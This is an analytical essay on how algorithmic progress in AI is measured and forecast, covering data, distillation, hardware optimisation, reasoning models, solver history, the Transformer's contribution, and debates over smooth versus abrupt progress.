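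These numbers are invented, and the real curves may differ for other reasons. The 88% is also an average over the whole grid, which the researchers ran at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with one training run per combination. Scores could be nearly additive overall even if the one combination that determines the joint gain fell short of the additive prediction.

Because the data and recipe changes interact, data's share of the gain depends on which change is made first, as with the Shapley values for image classifiers. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 baseline, data accounts for 12× of the 15× when it is changed first, or 92% on a logarithmic scale. It accounts for about 4×, or 52%, when the recipe is changed first.

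Data's share could be quite different in large models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took nearly 400,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in this experiment. The researchers expect careful data selection to help small models most, in line with the study of filtering that Forethought cites. They add that strict filtering may leave so little text that a large model has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Better recipes, however, may save more compute in larger runs.

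The results also depend on the choice of test. Training on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES questions are written in ordinary English prose. The experiment supports Millidge's claim about the selection of web text, at small scale. It doesn't test the rest of his claim because it left out synthetic text and expert-written examples, which are central to his argument.

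### Distillation and synthetic data

A model that learns from a stronger model's outputs can take very little compute to train, if the compute used to train the stronger model is left out. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, while using 3% of the compute that went into training BERT. By the usual accounting, that is a gain of about 33×, even though making DistilBERT required training BERT first.

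If training BERT, the teacher, takes 1 unit of compute, training the student takes another 0.03. The total is 1.03 units, slightly more than training BERT alone. If ten students share the teacher, each accounts for 0.13 units, a gain of about 8×. The 33× gain applies to a company that already owns the teacher, but it overstates what a fixed stock of compute can produce from scratch. The 1.03 total also omits the compute the teacher uses to generate its outputs.

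When the compute used to train teacher models is left out, growth in compute can look like better methods. If developers train a larger teacher every year and distil it into a student of constant size, the student's scores rise. A trend line will then show a fall in the compute needed for a given score, but part of that fall comes from the compute used on the teachers.

Estimates of how much distillation adds to the annual rate don't fit together well. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from training a small model on a larger one's explanations at about 10×. Yet *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves known distilled models out of its main estimate of 6× a year, and including them gives about 5×. Anson Ho thinks distillation and synthetic data could be the strongest part of the case for data, but is "not yet totally convinced that the numbers add up". Developers seldom disclose how they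 made a model, so the paper's exclusions are probably incomplete. Ho sees some chance that even OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it came out, was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

Whether synthetic data counts as data is partly a matter of convention. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that it belongs with algorithms, because a better algorithm produces it. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from games it played against itself, and few people would describe that as an improvement in data collection. Collections of problems with checkable answers are a similar case, because they were of little use for training until developers learned how to apply reinforcement learning to them.

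### Optimisation for particular hardware

Engineers also speed up training by fitting the software to the chips. They divide the work among processors, store numbers with fewer bits, or reorder a calculation so that the chip spends less time waiting for data from memory. Most of these changes leave the number of operations the same, so they shouldn't affect a measure based on FLOP, but they do affect estimates based on cost or training time.

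Byrnes accepts that these gains can be large. He guesses they could reach 20× over a hasty first version of the software, and perhaps 3× over a version that engineers have already improved for months. FlashAttention, a more efficient way to carry out one step of a Transformer, made some training runs three times faster. But he argues that such gains can't keep compounding, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its theoretical speed and a number can't take up less than one bit.

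Published utilisation figures support him. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves, and one commenter collected several examples: 30% for a run on a single chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 55% for a system called MegaScale in 2024 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. The highest is less than twice the lowest, and there is no clear upward trend. As clusters grow, chips lose more time communicating with each other, and engineers work hard to keep utilisation from falling.

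Gains in utilisation can be counted twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, and utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%, which makes training 1.5 times faster, and they may well report this as a 1.5× gain from better methods. An outsider who counts chips concludes that compute has doubled. Multiplying the two gives a threefold increase, but the company is performing only twice as many operations as before.

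New chips create a similar problem. If a chip handles low-precision numbers faster, engineers have to adapt the training method to benefit from it. The improvement then looks like hardware progress to someone comparing chip specifications and like algorithmic progress to the engineers who made it work.

A public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 as fast as possible offers a cleaner measurement, because the dataset and the target loss stay fixed. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), found that most of the fall in training time came from using fewer operations, while other software improvements contributed fairly little. He estimated that algorithmic progress, with data and model size fixed, was about 1.6× a year, close to what he and his colleagues had found at a fixed size in their experiments with LSTMs and Transformers. But the contest covers only small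 models, so it provides little evidence about the overhead of coordinating tens of thousands of chips.

### Methods that make larger runs and longer texts possible

Some important methods save few operations or none. A Transformer can in principle read a text of any length, but beyond a fairly short limit the original design needs so much memory that hardware utilisation falls sharply. A 2019 variant called multi-query attention made longer texts practical but somewhat reduced quality. Later designs recovered most of that quality while still needing little memory. YaRN adapts a model trained mainly on short texts to handle long ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to extend a model's context from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens in 2,000 training steps. Byrnes considers these methods very important but says he doesn't know how to quantify them.

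Other methods keep large training runs from failing. The adjustments to a network's weights can grow out of control as the network gets bigger, and a run may become unstable after weeks of training. The developers of Kimi K2, another Chinese model, modified their optimiser to prevent this and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss. A modification like this would show a compute-equivalent gain of about 1 if it were tested on a small model that was already stable. At full scale the gain may be undefined, because the old method wouldn't finish the run.

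The paper on the September 2026 experiment argues that the main value of work on model recipes was that it made larger amounts of compute usable, which the paper's own 3.7× figure doesn't capture. Forecasts that multiply growth in compute by a rate of algorithmic progress therefore assume some of this work, since compute could not have grown so fast without it.

### Post-training and reasoning

Developers can also improve a model after the main stage of training. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues expressed the benefits of many such techniques as compute-equivalent gains and compared them with the one-time compute needed to adapt the model and any extra compute needed for each use.

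| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20× on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9× on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| Having a trained checker choose among 100 answers | over 26× on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200× |
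| Running copies of the model as an agent | over 10× on a coding benchmark | none | about 80× |
| Training on human demonstrations and preferences (InstructGPT) | over 3,900× for following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | about 0.31% | unchanged |

Many of the figures are lower bounds because of how Davidson and colleagues obtained them. For example, the tool-using model in the first row had 6.7 billion parameters and beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain was therefore more than 20×, but we can't tell from the comparison how much more. The results come from other researchers' papers, at different scales, and Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how the gains change with training compute or how large they are when combined.

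The InstructGPT row shows that a large gain on one task may mean little for others. Making a model bigger probably does little to teach it to follow instructions, so the scaling curve is nearly flat, and dividing a real improvement by its small slope gives a very large number.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, brought a broader gain. Ho and Berg estimated it in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, and read off how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart, o1. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, their estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of around 10×.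 They think reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

The gain varied a good deal by task. About 10% of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning barely helped with creative writing or with working out where a photograph was taken. It helped most in mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

Part of the 10× comes from longer answers. To separate the effect of reasoning training from that of extra thinking, Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. They assumed that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added, and concluded that the training and the extra thinking contributed about equally. But even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one.

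A re-analysis of the same data in October 2025 allowed for this by estimating what the trained model would score if its answers were as short as the older model's. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the score rose by 34 percentage points, 6 from training and 28 from longer answers. Longer answers accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a set of competition problems. Training still mattered because it taught the model to use the extra length, but most of the measured gain required more compute for each question.

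A measure of training compute alone counts the full gain from reasoning training but leaves out the extra compute used to write longer answers. As a rough example, a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Suppose reasoning training adds 20% to that and improves performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. Reaching the same performance without reasoning would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a model about 3.2 times as large, so reasoning saves roughly 10²⁵ FLOP in training. Now suppose the reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens per answer and the larger model writes 500. At about two operations per parameter for each token, each answer from the reasoning model takes an extra 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which cancels the training saving after about 6 billion answers.

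Critics objected that MIRI's trend lines compare older models with newer ones that reason at length. One reply was that reasoning is simply a better method, as the Transformer was, but that the comparison may be improper if developers are using less compute to train models and more to run them.

The 10× estimate measures the gain from one innovation, so even a reliable estimate would not be an annual rate. How often developers find improvements of this size after the main training stage is an open question. The only yearly figure for post-training in Ho's survey is 3×, from Anthropic's safety policy, where Anthropic calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.

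### Why the price of using a model is a different quantity

After adjusting for hardware and competition, the price of reaching a fixed score has also fallen by about 3× a year. The similarity to the rate for training is a coincidence, though people sometimes cite it as confirmation of that rate. The price of an answer depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens it generates, and developers can lower it by spending more on training.

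Under the scaling law given earlier, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens has the same predicted loss as one with 250 million parameters and about 122 billion tokens. A developer who switches to the smaller model uses roughly 1.5 times as much compute for training but only a quarter as much for each token the model generates. Reasoning does the reverse, saving training compute but using more compute for each answer.

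*The Price of Progress* calculates the price of running a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens a model used by the lowest market price per token between April 2024 and November 2025. Among open models with the best combinations of price and performance, it estimates that the price of reaching a given score fell 4.6× a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7× a year on competition mathematics. Hardware costs fell by 30% a year, and removing that effect leaves 3.2× and 3.3×, with 90% intervals from about 1.5× to 7× or 8×.

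Restricting the sample makes a big difference. With all open models included, the hardware-adjusted factor is 1.9× on mathematics and 0.85× on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond figure would mean a given score became slightly more expensive. The paper's explanation is that many developers aim for things other than a low price on these tests, such as speed. Prices also fell much faster at high scores (31× a year) than at low ones (1.7×). Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose by 3× to 18× a year, because the newest models are bigger and produce longer outputs.

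Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in price. A commenter objected that distillation should give only a single improvement, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that the teacher models keep getting better. Someone might distil an older model into a student with 100 billion parameters, and a later, stronger one into a student with 40 billion that scores just as well. So prices could fall every year even if the distillation method didn't change. The price paper's definition of algorithmic progress is broad enough to include this, along with better data.

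Forecasters need both rates because the training rate helps determine who can build a system, while the rate for use determines how much work it can do on a given number of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems that carry out AI research, and explicitly defines compute as what is used to run them. Halving the compute needed to run these systems doubles the amount of research the same chips can support, which halving the compute needed to train them doesn't do by itself.

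### Amodei's estimate of four times a year

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei put the rate at "maybe ~4x/year", one of the most widely quoted estimates. As head of Anthropic, he has seen training results that outsiders have not. He describes progress as a series of "compute multipliers", most of them small (about 1.2×), some medium-sized (2×) and a few very large (10×).

Byrnes finds Amodei's figure of 4× a year hard to believe. Amodei had been working on Transformer language models for about seven years, and 4× a year over that period compounds to more than 16,000×. Even allowing for some vagueness, Byrnes thinks the claim must amount to at least 3,000×, but he estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved by less than 10× since 2018. He suspects that Amodei includes hardware-specific optimisation, and that some of it is counted again as growth in compute.

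Several commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, and his essay supports them. He starts from Hernandez and Brown's 1.68× a year, says that progress has probably sped up a lot since 2020, and later applies the 4× to "2023 and 2024". If the rate was 1.68× until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4× by 2025, the total over the seven years from 2018 would be about 330×, only a tenth of Byrnes's minimum. Byrnes doubts that progress sped up that much, because the easiest improvements should have come first. But the number of researchers also grew.

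The essay also supports part of Byrnes's suspicion. Amodei says that new hardware shifts the curve as better methods do, and that the 1.68× "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account", which implies that his 4× does. He then compares training costs in dollars, using the 4× to judge whether DeepSeek-V3 was surprisingly cheap. The 4× is therefore best read as a fall in cost. If a dollar buys 30% more operations each year, as Epoch AI estimates, about 3.1× remains for everything else, including better data and higher utilisation.

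Read this way, the figure is fairly ordinary, and a forecaster double counts only if they multiply it by growth in chips and in operations per dollar. It also leaves out reasoning, because Amodei treats reinforcement learning as something new to scale rather than a shift of the existing curve. He gives no data for the estimate and calls it a guess.

### Splitting a 600-fold fall in cost

The same ambiguity appears in nanochat's 600-fold saving over GPT-2, where the costs are public. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, for about $43,000. Seven years later, nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight Nvidia chips, for $73.

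Byrnes splits this saving into four factors. He bases the hardware factor on a published figure, the same 30% annual improvement compounded over seven years, and guesses the other three. He thinks data probably played a large role, because nanochat was trained on selected educational pages, while GPT-2 was trained on whatever Reddit users had linked to, and school-like knowledge helps on the tests.

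If his guesses are right, the annual rate depends heavily on which factors it includes.

| Included in the rate | Total gain | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | 5× | 1.26× |
| Learning algorithms and data | 40× | 1.69× |
| The above and software optimisation | 100× | 1.93× |
| The above and cheaper hardware | 600× | 2.49× |

Only the first row covers algorithms in the ordinary sense. The second is closest to the usual definition of algorithmic progress, and the last is the kind of rate Amodei seems to have had in mind.

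The September 2026 experiment allows a rough check of Byrnes's earlier guesses, since it also starts from GPT-2's recipe and a copy of its training text. Its separate gains of 12× for data and 3.7× for the recipe are not far from his 8× and 5×. But the combined gain was only about 15×, compared with his 40×. If the combined gain were also 15× for nanochat, hardware and optimisation would have to account for a factor of 40 rather than 15.

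Byrnes himself notes that some of the difference could come from newer chips that suit Transformers better than their theoretical speed suggests. A commenter with low confidence in the numbers doubted that optimisation could supply much more, because TPUs already ran the main calculations efficiently in 2019. The two comparisons also use different tests and amounts of compute, which could easily account for a factor of two or three.

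## Whether the curve is smooth and where paradigm shifts appear on it

A forecast that extends one annual rate assumes that algorithmic progress is smooth. "Smooth" can mean that the data points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, that the line keeps the same slope throughout, or that a line fitted to the early points predicts the later ones. Forecasters need the last of these, and points that lie close to a line in hindsight may not have been predictable from the early data.

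In the ImageNet record that Hernandez and Brown compiled, for example, a line that starts at AlexNet and halves the compute needed every 16 months gives savings of 2.8× by 2014, 13× by 2017, 23× by 2018 and 38× by 2019. The best networks of those years achieved 4.3×, 21×, 25× and 44×, all within a factor of 1.6 of the line. Hernandez and Brown say that most researchers found the gains surprisingly regular. But a forecaster in 2014 had only two record-holders, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Extending a line through those two would have predicted a 165-fold saving by 2019, almost four times the actual one.

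Paradigm shifts, in which one basic kind of method replaces another, are the hardest case for a forecaster. For example, Transformers replaced recurrent networks such as the LSTM. If most progress comes from a few such shifts, extending a line through past data does little to predict when the next one will come.

### How uneven steps add up to a steady line

A total can rise steadily even if every advance is a jump. Suppose innovations arrive at random, with n expected over some period, and each multiplies efficiency by some factor. Let the logarithms of these factors follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so that small gains are common and large ones rare. The total log gain then averages nm, and its variance is 2nm². The standard deviation divided by the mean is

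relative spread = √(2nm²)/(nm) = √(2/n).

Half of the variance comes from uncertainty about how many innovations will arrive, and half from uncertainty about their sizes. On a log scale, the standard deviation is about 22% of the expected total when 40 innovations are expected, and 82% when 3 are expected. If the expected total is 100×, the range within one standard deviation is 36× to 280× with 40 expected innovations, and 2.3× to 4,300× with 3. With 3 expected, there is also a 5% chance that none arrives.

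The spread also depends on the length of the period. A field with forty innovations in a decade averages four a year, and the spread for a single year is 71%, so its progress can look steady over ten years but erratic from one year to the next.

If a few innovations are much larger than the rest, having many small ones doesn't make the curve much smoother. For gains of known size, the corresponding estimate of the spread is the square root of the sum of their squared shares of the log total. In the decomposition by Gundlach and colleagues, the move from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the log gain, the better split between parameters and data for 16%, and everything else for 12%. Even if "everything else" consists of a hundred small refinements, the spread is about 74%, close to the case of three innovations.

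Even a large jump can be invisible in the data. If a method cuts the compute needed 16-fold overnight, but the nearest measured models date from two years before and two years after, the line between them falls by a factor of 2 a year. Gradual adoption has the same effect. If a quarter of developers switch to the method each year, the geometric mean of their efficiency doubles every year for four years. A regression that assumes exponential progress, like the main one by Ho and colleagues, will give a constant rate in both cases.

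A new method may also be worse than the old one at small scales. Ho and colleagues note that older architectures such as the LSTM can be more efficient than the Transformer there. A developer who switches at the compute budget where the two methods perform equally well gains nothing immediately, but gains more from each later increase in compute. On a chart of the best models, this shift would appear as a bend rather than a jump.

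### Solvers and textbook algorithms

Optimisation software has a longer record than neural networks, and its old versions still run. Companies use linear programming to find the cheapest plan that satisfies constraints such as a refinery's capacity and its customers' orders. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities, such as the number of factories to open, to be whole numbers, which makes the problems much harder.

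*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes a test of twelve versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver. Bixby ran them on identical machines with 1,892 real problems and a limit of 30,000 seconds per attempt. The average speedups from one version to the next multiply to over 29,000×. Three of the eleven upgrades, with speedups of 3.1×, nearly 5.5× and, in 1998, more than 10×, account for half of this total on a logarithmic scale. The other eight averaged about 1.9× each.

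The jump in 1998 came from slow adoption, which let about thirty years of gradual progress in theory reach users all at once. That theory included cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones. In the 1980s researchers modified commercial solvers to show that such ideas worked on real problems, but commercial developers kept the basic methods of the 1970s until CPLEX's developers set out to include as many of the unused ideas as they could. In *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), a chart of solver speeds up to 2019 labels this jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog".

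Hernandez and Brown plotted the same tests by release date, adding results for Gurobi, a later solver. They found that speed doubled every 13 months, a trend they called "surprisingly consistent" over 21 years. Both descriptions are accurate, because the total gain is about 470,000× and even a tenfold jump takes up only 18% of the height of a logarithmic chart. Hernandez and Brown also say that averaging over many problems of varying difficulty smooths the curve. They caution that Bixby ran the company that makes Gurobi and had an incentive to show a lot of progress.

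How smooth the curve looks can also depend on the horizontal axis. One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's post looked at the public contest to train a small GPT-2 quickly. They found that progress plotted by record number was fairly regular after a faster early phase, but progress over calendar time was very uneven. Regularity from one record to the next is of limited use for forecasting, which requires dates.

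In linear programming, past progress has been a poor guide to future progress. In the 1980s, after nearly 40 years of development, the general feeling was that the software had matured and only faster machines would help. But from 1988 to 2004, better algorithms made one leading solver about 3,300 times faster, or 1.66× a year. Extrapolating that rate from 2004 to 2012 would have predicted another 57× speedup, but according to Bixby, the standard algorithms essentially did not improve over those years.

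Ho and colleagues summarise a later comparison by Koch and colleagues, which found speedups of 9× for linear programming and 50× for mixed-integer programming between about 2001 and 2020. These equal roughly 12% and 22% a year, far slower than in Bixby's tests, although the two studies used different problems.

Long refinement after a paradigm shift mattered a great deal for SAT solvers, which determine whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. In the late 1990s, researchers began building solvers that learn a new rule from each dead end, a change often called the "CDCL Revolution". In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three old and three new solvers on two computers, one from 1999 and one from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems.

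| | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers (1996 to 2003) | 37 to 73 | 71 to 93 |
| New solvers (2016 to 2019) | 77 to 106 | 188 to 195 |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new machine. All three old solvers already learned from dead ends in this way, so the comparison mostly measures later improvements within the same paradigm. Those improvements had about as much effect as twenty years of better hardware. The test can't show whether they arrived steadily, because it compares only two periods.

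Progress is much less smooth for individual textbook algorithms than in solver tests, which average over hundreds of problems. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, where each family solves one problem, such as sorting a list. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because the first algorithm needed exponentially more steps as the input grew and a later one did not. Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth progress of hardware with the "large, but infrequent improvements" of algorithms.

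They found only 1.44 improvements per family after the first algorithm. Even if the sizes of these improvements varied no more than in the random-arrival example, the relative spread would be about 118% for one family and 11% for all 163 improvements pooled. A broad average can therefore be steady even when nearly every problem within it either doesn't improve or improves in large jumps.

Some of this lumpiness arises because Sherry and Thompson record an improvement only when an algorithm's worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the input. A refinement that makes every run three times faster doesn't count, although developers of solvers and neural networks make many improvements of that kind. In the 65% of algorithm families where they could reconstruct the constant factors they had ignored, Sherry and Thompson found little difference between the first and last algorithm.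 This supports their totals, but it doesn't show any small improvements in between.

The rate also depends on the size of the problem, as it does for language models. The median family improved 6% a year for inputs of a thousand items and 28% a year for inputs of a billion. Progress also slowed. Researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s but smaller shares in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit.

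Katja Grace's earlier survey, which Hernandez and Brown quote, covered chess, Go, physics simulation and solvers. She found that improvements tended to be incremental, "forming a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Grace thought her estimates were probably optimistic, because fields that progress quickly attract attention and fields with good measures tend to progress faster. The same selection could make progress look smoother than it is, since few people plot fields that aren't progressing.

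### How large a step the Transformer was

To measure the Transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues added to their regression a factor that multiplies the loss of every Transformer, whatever its size. They fitted the regression to 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. The Transformer lowered the loss by an estimated 4.6%, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 7.0%.

This small change in loss is worth a lot of compute because their fitted scaling curve is so flat. Their exponents for parameters and data, 0.068 and 0.040, combine into an exponent for compute of

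(0.068 × 0.040)/(0.068 + 0.040) = 0.025

when developers split compute in the best way. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by only 5.6%, so a reduction of 4.6% is worth about 6.5 times the compute. Ho and colleagues' own calculation, over 100 resamples of the data, gives a median gain of 7.2×, with an interval from 3.3× to 45.7×.

They describe the Transformer's 7.2× gain as nearly two years of progress. At a halving time of 8.4 months, a gain of that size takes 24 months, with an interval of 14 months to almost four years. It is about a fifth of their 22,000× total on a logarithmic scale, so the Transformer was a large step but not the main source of progress.

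The equation restricts the factor to values between 0 and 1, so it could not have shown that the Transformer made no difference or did harm. Ho and colleagues chose this restriction to make the fitting more stable. They also did not control for the length of the text that models process, and tests on longer texts might favour the Transformer more.

They then looked for a change in the rate of progress. For each year from 2016 to 2020, they let the halving time differ before and after the start of that year. Progress was faster afterwards in every case, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but warned that the test had too little statistical power to rule out a smaller one.

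The result for 2017 is suggestive but hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues have little data from before that year, so the earlier rate is uncertain. They also tried five dates, which makes it more likely that one would stand out by chance. And the test looks for a lasting change in the rate, whereas a one-time gain of 7× would raise the level without changing the later rate. The test gives better evidence against the opposite idea, that progress faded once developers had the Transformer, because the estimated rate rises slightly when the break is placed at the start of 2018.

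Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the total gain to the same change, compared with about 20% in the other estimate. The gap comes mostly from how large a gain each estimate assigns to the change, 352× compared with 7.2×, and little from the difference in totals. On a logarithmic scale, 352× would still be 59% of the 22,000× total, and 7.2× would be only 24% of Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360×.

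Most of the difference comes from how the two studies treat scale. Ho and colleagues use the same scaling exponents for all architectures, and their factor lowers the loss by the same percentage at every budget, so the compute gain hardly changes with scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. They estimate it at about 77× for 2017 budgets and higher for later ones.

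Gundlach and colleagues write that their 77× is only slightly above earlier estimates, including 60× from Ho and colleagues. The 60× seems to be a mix-up. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2×, and the 61× gain they mention comes from Hernandez and Brown's comparison of two translation systems.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, one discovery followed by steady growth in budgets could produce much of the smooth curve. They conclude that progress is more "punctuated" than exponential trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. This conclusion depends on extrapolating the LSTM's curve a long way. The gap between their total and Ho and colleagues' is about a fifth of the larger total on a logarithmic scale, and many small improvements could fill it. The two studies agree that the Transformer was the largest single step, but not on whether it contributed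 more than everything else combined.

### Reasoning models and the slope of recent trends

The data in both studies end in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines the later period with four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI);
- the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if a model completes such tasks half the time;
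- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth in the length of tasks.

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. One was a straight line. Another had separate lines for reasoning models and for the rest, which allowed for both a jump and a change of slope. A third could have a break wherever the data suggested one. The other five could bend upwards at different speeds, the fastest being a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

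A curve with more parameters can always fit past data more closely, so they compared the curves on data they had held back. They fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated this. This tests the smoothness that forecasters need, which is whether past models predict later ones. They also prepared the data in four ways, for example by keeping only record-holders or only major releases, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

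On three of the four measures, a single straight line fitted to data since 2023 predicted worse than curves that allowed for acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. As an invented example, suppose older models gained 6 points a year, while reasoning models started 4 points higher and gained 15 points a year. After one year, a forecast based on the older models' line would be 13 points too low for reasoning models.

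WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Each model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, and companies have worked hard to improve performance on them. Progress in areas such as writing or legal judgement may not have sped up in the same way.

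The study gives stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it did so in one jump. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. The split between models isn't clean either, because within a few months developers began to use more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more compute for each answer. Nobody could have drawn the second line before the first reasoning models came out, so the test shows that the two lines are useful once a shift has begun, but not that they can predict one.

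These trends reflect compute as well as methods. If developers use much more compute for reinforcement learning or longer answers, capability can accelerate even if algorithms don't improve any faster. Steady growth in compute can also hide a stall in methods. If compute adds 6 points a year, and better methods add 4 points one year and none the next, the total rises by 10 points and then by 6. The chart would show a modest slowdown, although methods had stopped improving.

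### What a line through several paradigms describes

One defense of the single line is that it tracks the best performance available from any method. On this view, each method follows an S-shaped curve, with slow gains at first, then fast ones, then a plateau. Developers move to another method before the current one flattens out, so the best available performance follows the upper edge of all the curves. The Transformer and reasoning training are then continuations of the trend rather than exceptions to it.

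Linear programming partly fits this picture. Bixby's figure of 3,300× uses the fastest of three algorithms on each problem, and the original, the primal simplex method, is now rarely the fastest. But a replacement may not arrive in time. None did for linear programming between 2004 and 2012, and about half of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families hardly improved for decades. A steady upper edge in the past is therefore weak evidence that it will stay steady, unless something about the field explains why new methods keep arriving.

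If progress is punctuated, as Gundlach and colleagues believe, the line mostly describes how developers exploit one paradigm. It may predict well for years and still contain almost no information about the next shift. Too few shifts have occurred to estimate how often they happen. If two are expected in a decade, the random-arrival formula gives a relative spread of 100%. Gundlach and colleagues add that future progress may depend on finding new architectures, because the refinements they tested contributed so little. The SAT results are a reason for caution about that inference, since refinement within one paradigm achieved a great deal in that field.

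A more basic objection is that a new paradigm may let people do things that no amount of compute would have achieved with the old one. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists changes that he thinks can't really be quantified as efficiency, including training on human feedback, long reasoning, image handling, and tool use. The same problem arises with classical algorithms. Sherry and Thompson write that when a new algorithm replaces exponential growth in the number of steps with something slower, it makes problems solvable in a way that no hardware improvement could. The efficiency gain then grows without limit as the problem gets larger, so any single figure for it is arbitrary.

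A commenter on Byrnes's post disagreed about language models, arguing that the gains from training on human feedback and reasoning can be measured as efficiency because a much smaller model with this training can match a larger one without it. But the same commenter said that reasoning training made advanced mathematics and programming possible when they had been far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Both claims can be true of different tasks, since an efficiency gain can be calculated unless the old method's scores had levelled off.

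A finite gain can also feel like a change of kind to users. The 1998 version of CPLEX was a little more than 10 times faster than the previous version. According to Bixby, users could then solve a large share of real mixed-integer problems with the default settings, arguably for the first time. He thinks leading researchers would have called that impossible shortly before. A tenfold gain doesn't stand out on a chart that covers a factor of 470,000, so the practical effects can be abrupt even when the efficiency curve is smooth.

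### Continuity and abrupt change

The argument over smoothness is part of an older one about whether advanced AI will arrive gradually. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and the best-known defender of gradual change, argued in a 2018 essay that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. For most technologies, a slightly worse version is easier to make and nearly as useful, so if many people are trying, it should come first. Each new system would then replace one that was almost as good, and capabilities would rise quickly but continuously.

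Christiano also made a more specific claim that year, which Byrnes quotes. He found it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could get close to the state of the art in two main branches of machine learning within three years if they had a big budget and all the non-AI technology of 2017, including its hardware, data and software tools. If so, researchers are never far from the best that their hardware and data allow. Progress in methods would then mostly follow hardware and data, which grow fairly steadily.

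Byrnes starts from much the same premise and expects an abrupt change. He agrees that people quickly approach the limit of how efficiently they can do a given thing, but he makes an exception for paradigm shifts, which involve doing something different. He expects a new paradigm to replace language models. If researchers soon reach its limit too, little time will pass between the first working version and a very powerful one. He adds that this paradigm would not depend on training data, and that training a system from scratch to human-level generality would take very little compute. Researchers could then run and improve experiments much faster than they can with language models.

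Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports his premise, because he estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved fairly little since the Transformer. He says that this is not strong evidence, and that other cases, such as image classifiers, might look different.

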